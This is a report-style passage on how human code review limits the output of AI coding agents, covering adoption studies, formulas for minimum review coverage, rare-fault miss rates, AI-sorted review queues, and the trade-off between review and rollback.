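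A much larger study suggests that most companies respond differently. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares software companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools, making use of their different adoption dates. The November version covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the study's main estimates of what happened after companies adopted AI agents.

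| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck. Changes wait longer for a reviewer, and reviews take longer once they start. In the August version, they also found that a larger share of changes needed revision, and they found no significant rise in completed tasks. In the November version, the rise in completed tasks is only borderline significant.

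Woodruff had written that most teams using AI approve code with little real review and ship software that breaks more often, but he withdrew both claims after reading the study. It found that review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, and that bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff adds that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

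Reviewers at these firms may have kept up because their workload grew much less. Pull requests rose by about a third, compared with a tripling at the company that set a target. The target may also have encouraged quick approvals. Reviewers at that company still checked AI-written changes, which received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

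Review is hard to expand by hiring. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, which a new employee needs time to learn.

The people who rely most on agents may get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. For "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before agentic tools were in use, so automation can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

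Less direct evidence also points to a human bottleneck. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools together raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, which can include deciding what to build as well as reviewing the code.

Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering directors also began to describe review rather than coding as the bottleneck around January 2026, when AI models started writing more and better code at most companies. This is an impression from conversations and has not been measured.

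### How much review is enough?

Coverage is the share of items that people can review. A team that can review 100 changes a week covers all of them when agents produce 100, and a third when agents produce 300. To cover all 300, the team would have to review three times as fast. Otherwise it has to choose which changes to read.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much coverage a quality target requires. Let *q* be the share of work that is correct before review and *c* the reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers correct every fault they catch, the share of correct work after review is

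*q* + (1 − *q*) × *c* × *K*/*N*

To reach a target *p*, coverage must therefore be at least

(*p* − *q*) / ((1 − *q*) × *c*)

The first row of the table is Azevedo's example, and the other rows apply the same formula to different numbers.

| Correct before review | Detection rate | Target | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 75% | 65% | 80% | 31% |
| 55% | 50% | 80% | Impossible |
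| 95% | 65% | 99% | Impossible |

When the share of agents' work that is correct rises from 55% to 75%, less of it needs review, and the same reviewers can handle almost three times as many items. But if reviewers miss too many faults, even reviewing every item isn't enough. In the last row, doing so would raise the share of correct work to only 98.3%.

Review can also hide how good the agent is, which Azevedo calls masking. Suppose an agent gets 67% of its work right and reviewers catch and fix 70% of its faults. About 90% of the finished work is then correct. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent is reliable and stop the reviews, and the share of correct work would fall back to 67%. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction.

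Azevedo tested the theory mainly on simulations built from its own assumptions, so their agreement with the formulas is weak evidence that the formulas hold in real workplaces. The model assumes that agents fail independently and don't adapt to being checked. It also assumes that reviewers' detection rate stays the same regardless of workload, although a reviewer with twice as many changes to read may read each one less carefully.

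People's capacity to check work limits the depth of delegation directly only if they have to approve hand-offs. In the earlier tree with 1,000 pieces of work, a person who checks every delegate's result must read 1,110 items, while a person who checks only the final report reads one, no matter how many levels are below it. But that report may be long, and its faults may be hard to see. The person may also use the time saved to start more jobs, which raises *N* again.

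### How well do people catch rare faults?

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

More accurate agents would still leave fewer faults in the finished work. At the miss rates in the experiment, reviewers of 100 items would let through 3.5 faults when half the items were faulty, 1.6 when a tenth were, and 0.3 when one was. If their miss rate had stayed the same as when half the items were faulty, the last figure would be 0.07. The exact rates may not apply to code review, since reading code is different from searching an image. The experiment mainly shows that a detection rate measured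 when faults are common can overestimate the share that reviewers catch when faults are rare.

Airport security managers insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans so that screeners have something to find. A principal could likewise plant known faults in the work that people review, and measure how often reviewers find them. But someone would have to make sure that none of the planted faults reaches the finished product.

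Reviewers who are short of time can skim everything or read a selection carefully. In an example constructed for this report, a team has just enough time to catch 90% of the faults in 100 changes, and then the number of changes triples. Under the effort curve that Huang and colleagues use, giving each change a third of the usual effort catches 54% of faults, while reading a random third as carefully as before catches 30%. If the team could identify the third of changes that contains 80% of the faults, reading those changes carefully would catch 72% of all faults.

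Skimming does well in this example because the curve is drawn so that reviewers find faults fastest in the first few minutes. If reviewers have to understand the whole change before they can notice anything wrong, they catch almost nothing by skimming.

### Confirming and repairing security flaws

AI can also search software for security flaws and report them to the people who maintain it. For each report, the maintainers have to confirm that the flaw is real, then repair it without breaking anything else.

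A maintainer can confirm a reported flaw quickly if the report includes a program that triggers it, because they only have to run the program in a safe environment. Confirming it takes longer if the report only describes a suspicious piece of code. To repair the flaw, the maintainer has to find its cause, write and test a change, and release a new version. AI can write the repair too, but the maintainer then has to review that as well.

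Whether maintainers spend more time checking reports or repairing flaws depends on what share of the reports are correct. Suppose 5,000 reports each take one hour to check, and each real flaw takes ten hours to repair. If 80% of the reports are correct, checking takes 5,000 hours and repairs take 40,000, so even instant checking would save only 11% of the work. If just 5% are correct, repairs take 2,500 hours and checking accounts for two-thirds of the total. In that case, more accurate reports would help maintainers more than faster repairs.

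The maintainers may not have asked for this work. A company that runs an AI system to search for flaws can decide how many to report, but the maintainers do much of the work each report requires. Some of the work created by delegation therefore falls to people outside the chain.

### Can people safely read less?

A project can keep full human review by accepting less work. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, describes how the open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people. This protects the reviewers, but the project loses good work from strangers, and someone has to decide whom to trust.

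A company that slows down could give up a great deal of output. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises 341.4%. Woodruff worries that companies will respond to numbers like these by weakening review. A manager who looks only at approval times can't tell whether reviewers have become faster or have stopped reading.

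#### Reading the decisions instead of the code

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes that people check a project's decisions and contracts, which are short and change slowly, and that software checks every change against them. The argument rests on a model of changes that rely on outdated information. If each change uses *k* facts, each of which is outdated with probability *s*, the share of changes that rely on at least one outdated fact is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. When agents make *r* changes, people can review only *m* of them, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the affected changes they read, the number that escape is

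(1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*) × (*r* − *m* × *d*)

Gholinejad's illustrative values are *k* = 5, *s* = 5% and *d* = 80%. If people can review 100 changes a week, about 4.5 affected changes go undetected when agents make 100 a week. When agents make 300, about 50 go undetected, eleven times as many. An automated check that catches 90% of affected changes, run on all 300, would reduce the 50 to about 7.

These numbers are hypothetical, and Gholinejad reports no measured effect of the method. The work shifts to keeping the records correct, because an automated check can't detect an outdated decision that nobody has flagged. Keeping records correct is difficult in practice. Gholinejad examined 452 popular code repositories, nearly half of which had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations in the code, 9.5% to 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how he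 counted.

#### Letting AI sort the queue

AI can also decide which changes people should read. Many companies already have the tools for this. Chen and Stratton found that 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review, although people still wrote most of the reviews and comments. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its platform.

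A good sorter makes the best use of limited human time, as in the example where reading the riskiest third caught 72% of faults. But the team then depends on the sorter's judgement about the other two-thirds. If people never read the changes the AI marks as safe, they will rarely learn about its mistakes, so they also need to read a random sample of those changes, sized the way auditors size theirs. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can merge without human approval and tracking the code that people no longer review.

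#### Relying on tests and rollback

Automated tests cover every change without using reviewers' time, but someone still has to decide what the tests should require. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both, so people may need to review the tests as carefully as they used to review the code.

A company can also release a change with little review and roll it back if something goes wrong. This works best when faults are noticed quickly. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, a review costs $50 and catches 65% of faults, and each fault costs $200 an hour until someone notices it. If faults take two hours to notice, review prevents an average loss of $13 per change, which is less than it costs. If they take 100 hours, it prevents an average loss of $650. The two approaches cost the same when faults take about eight hours to notice.

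Relying on rollback moves the burden from reviewers to the people and programs that monitor the system. Rollback also gets harder with time, because later changes may depend on the faulty one. A team that merges 50 changes a day and takes four days to notice a fault may have to sort through 200 newer changes before it can safely remove the old one. Faster agents increase that number unless monitoring also speeds up.

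Restoring the old code can't undo some kinds of damage, such as leaked customer data or money sent to a criminal. A hidden vulnerability may also cause no trouble that monitoring could detect until someone exploits it. Changes that could do this kind of damage need a reliable check before release, just as auditors examine high-risk items individually.
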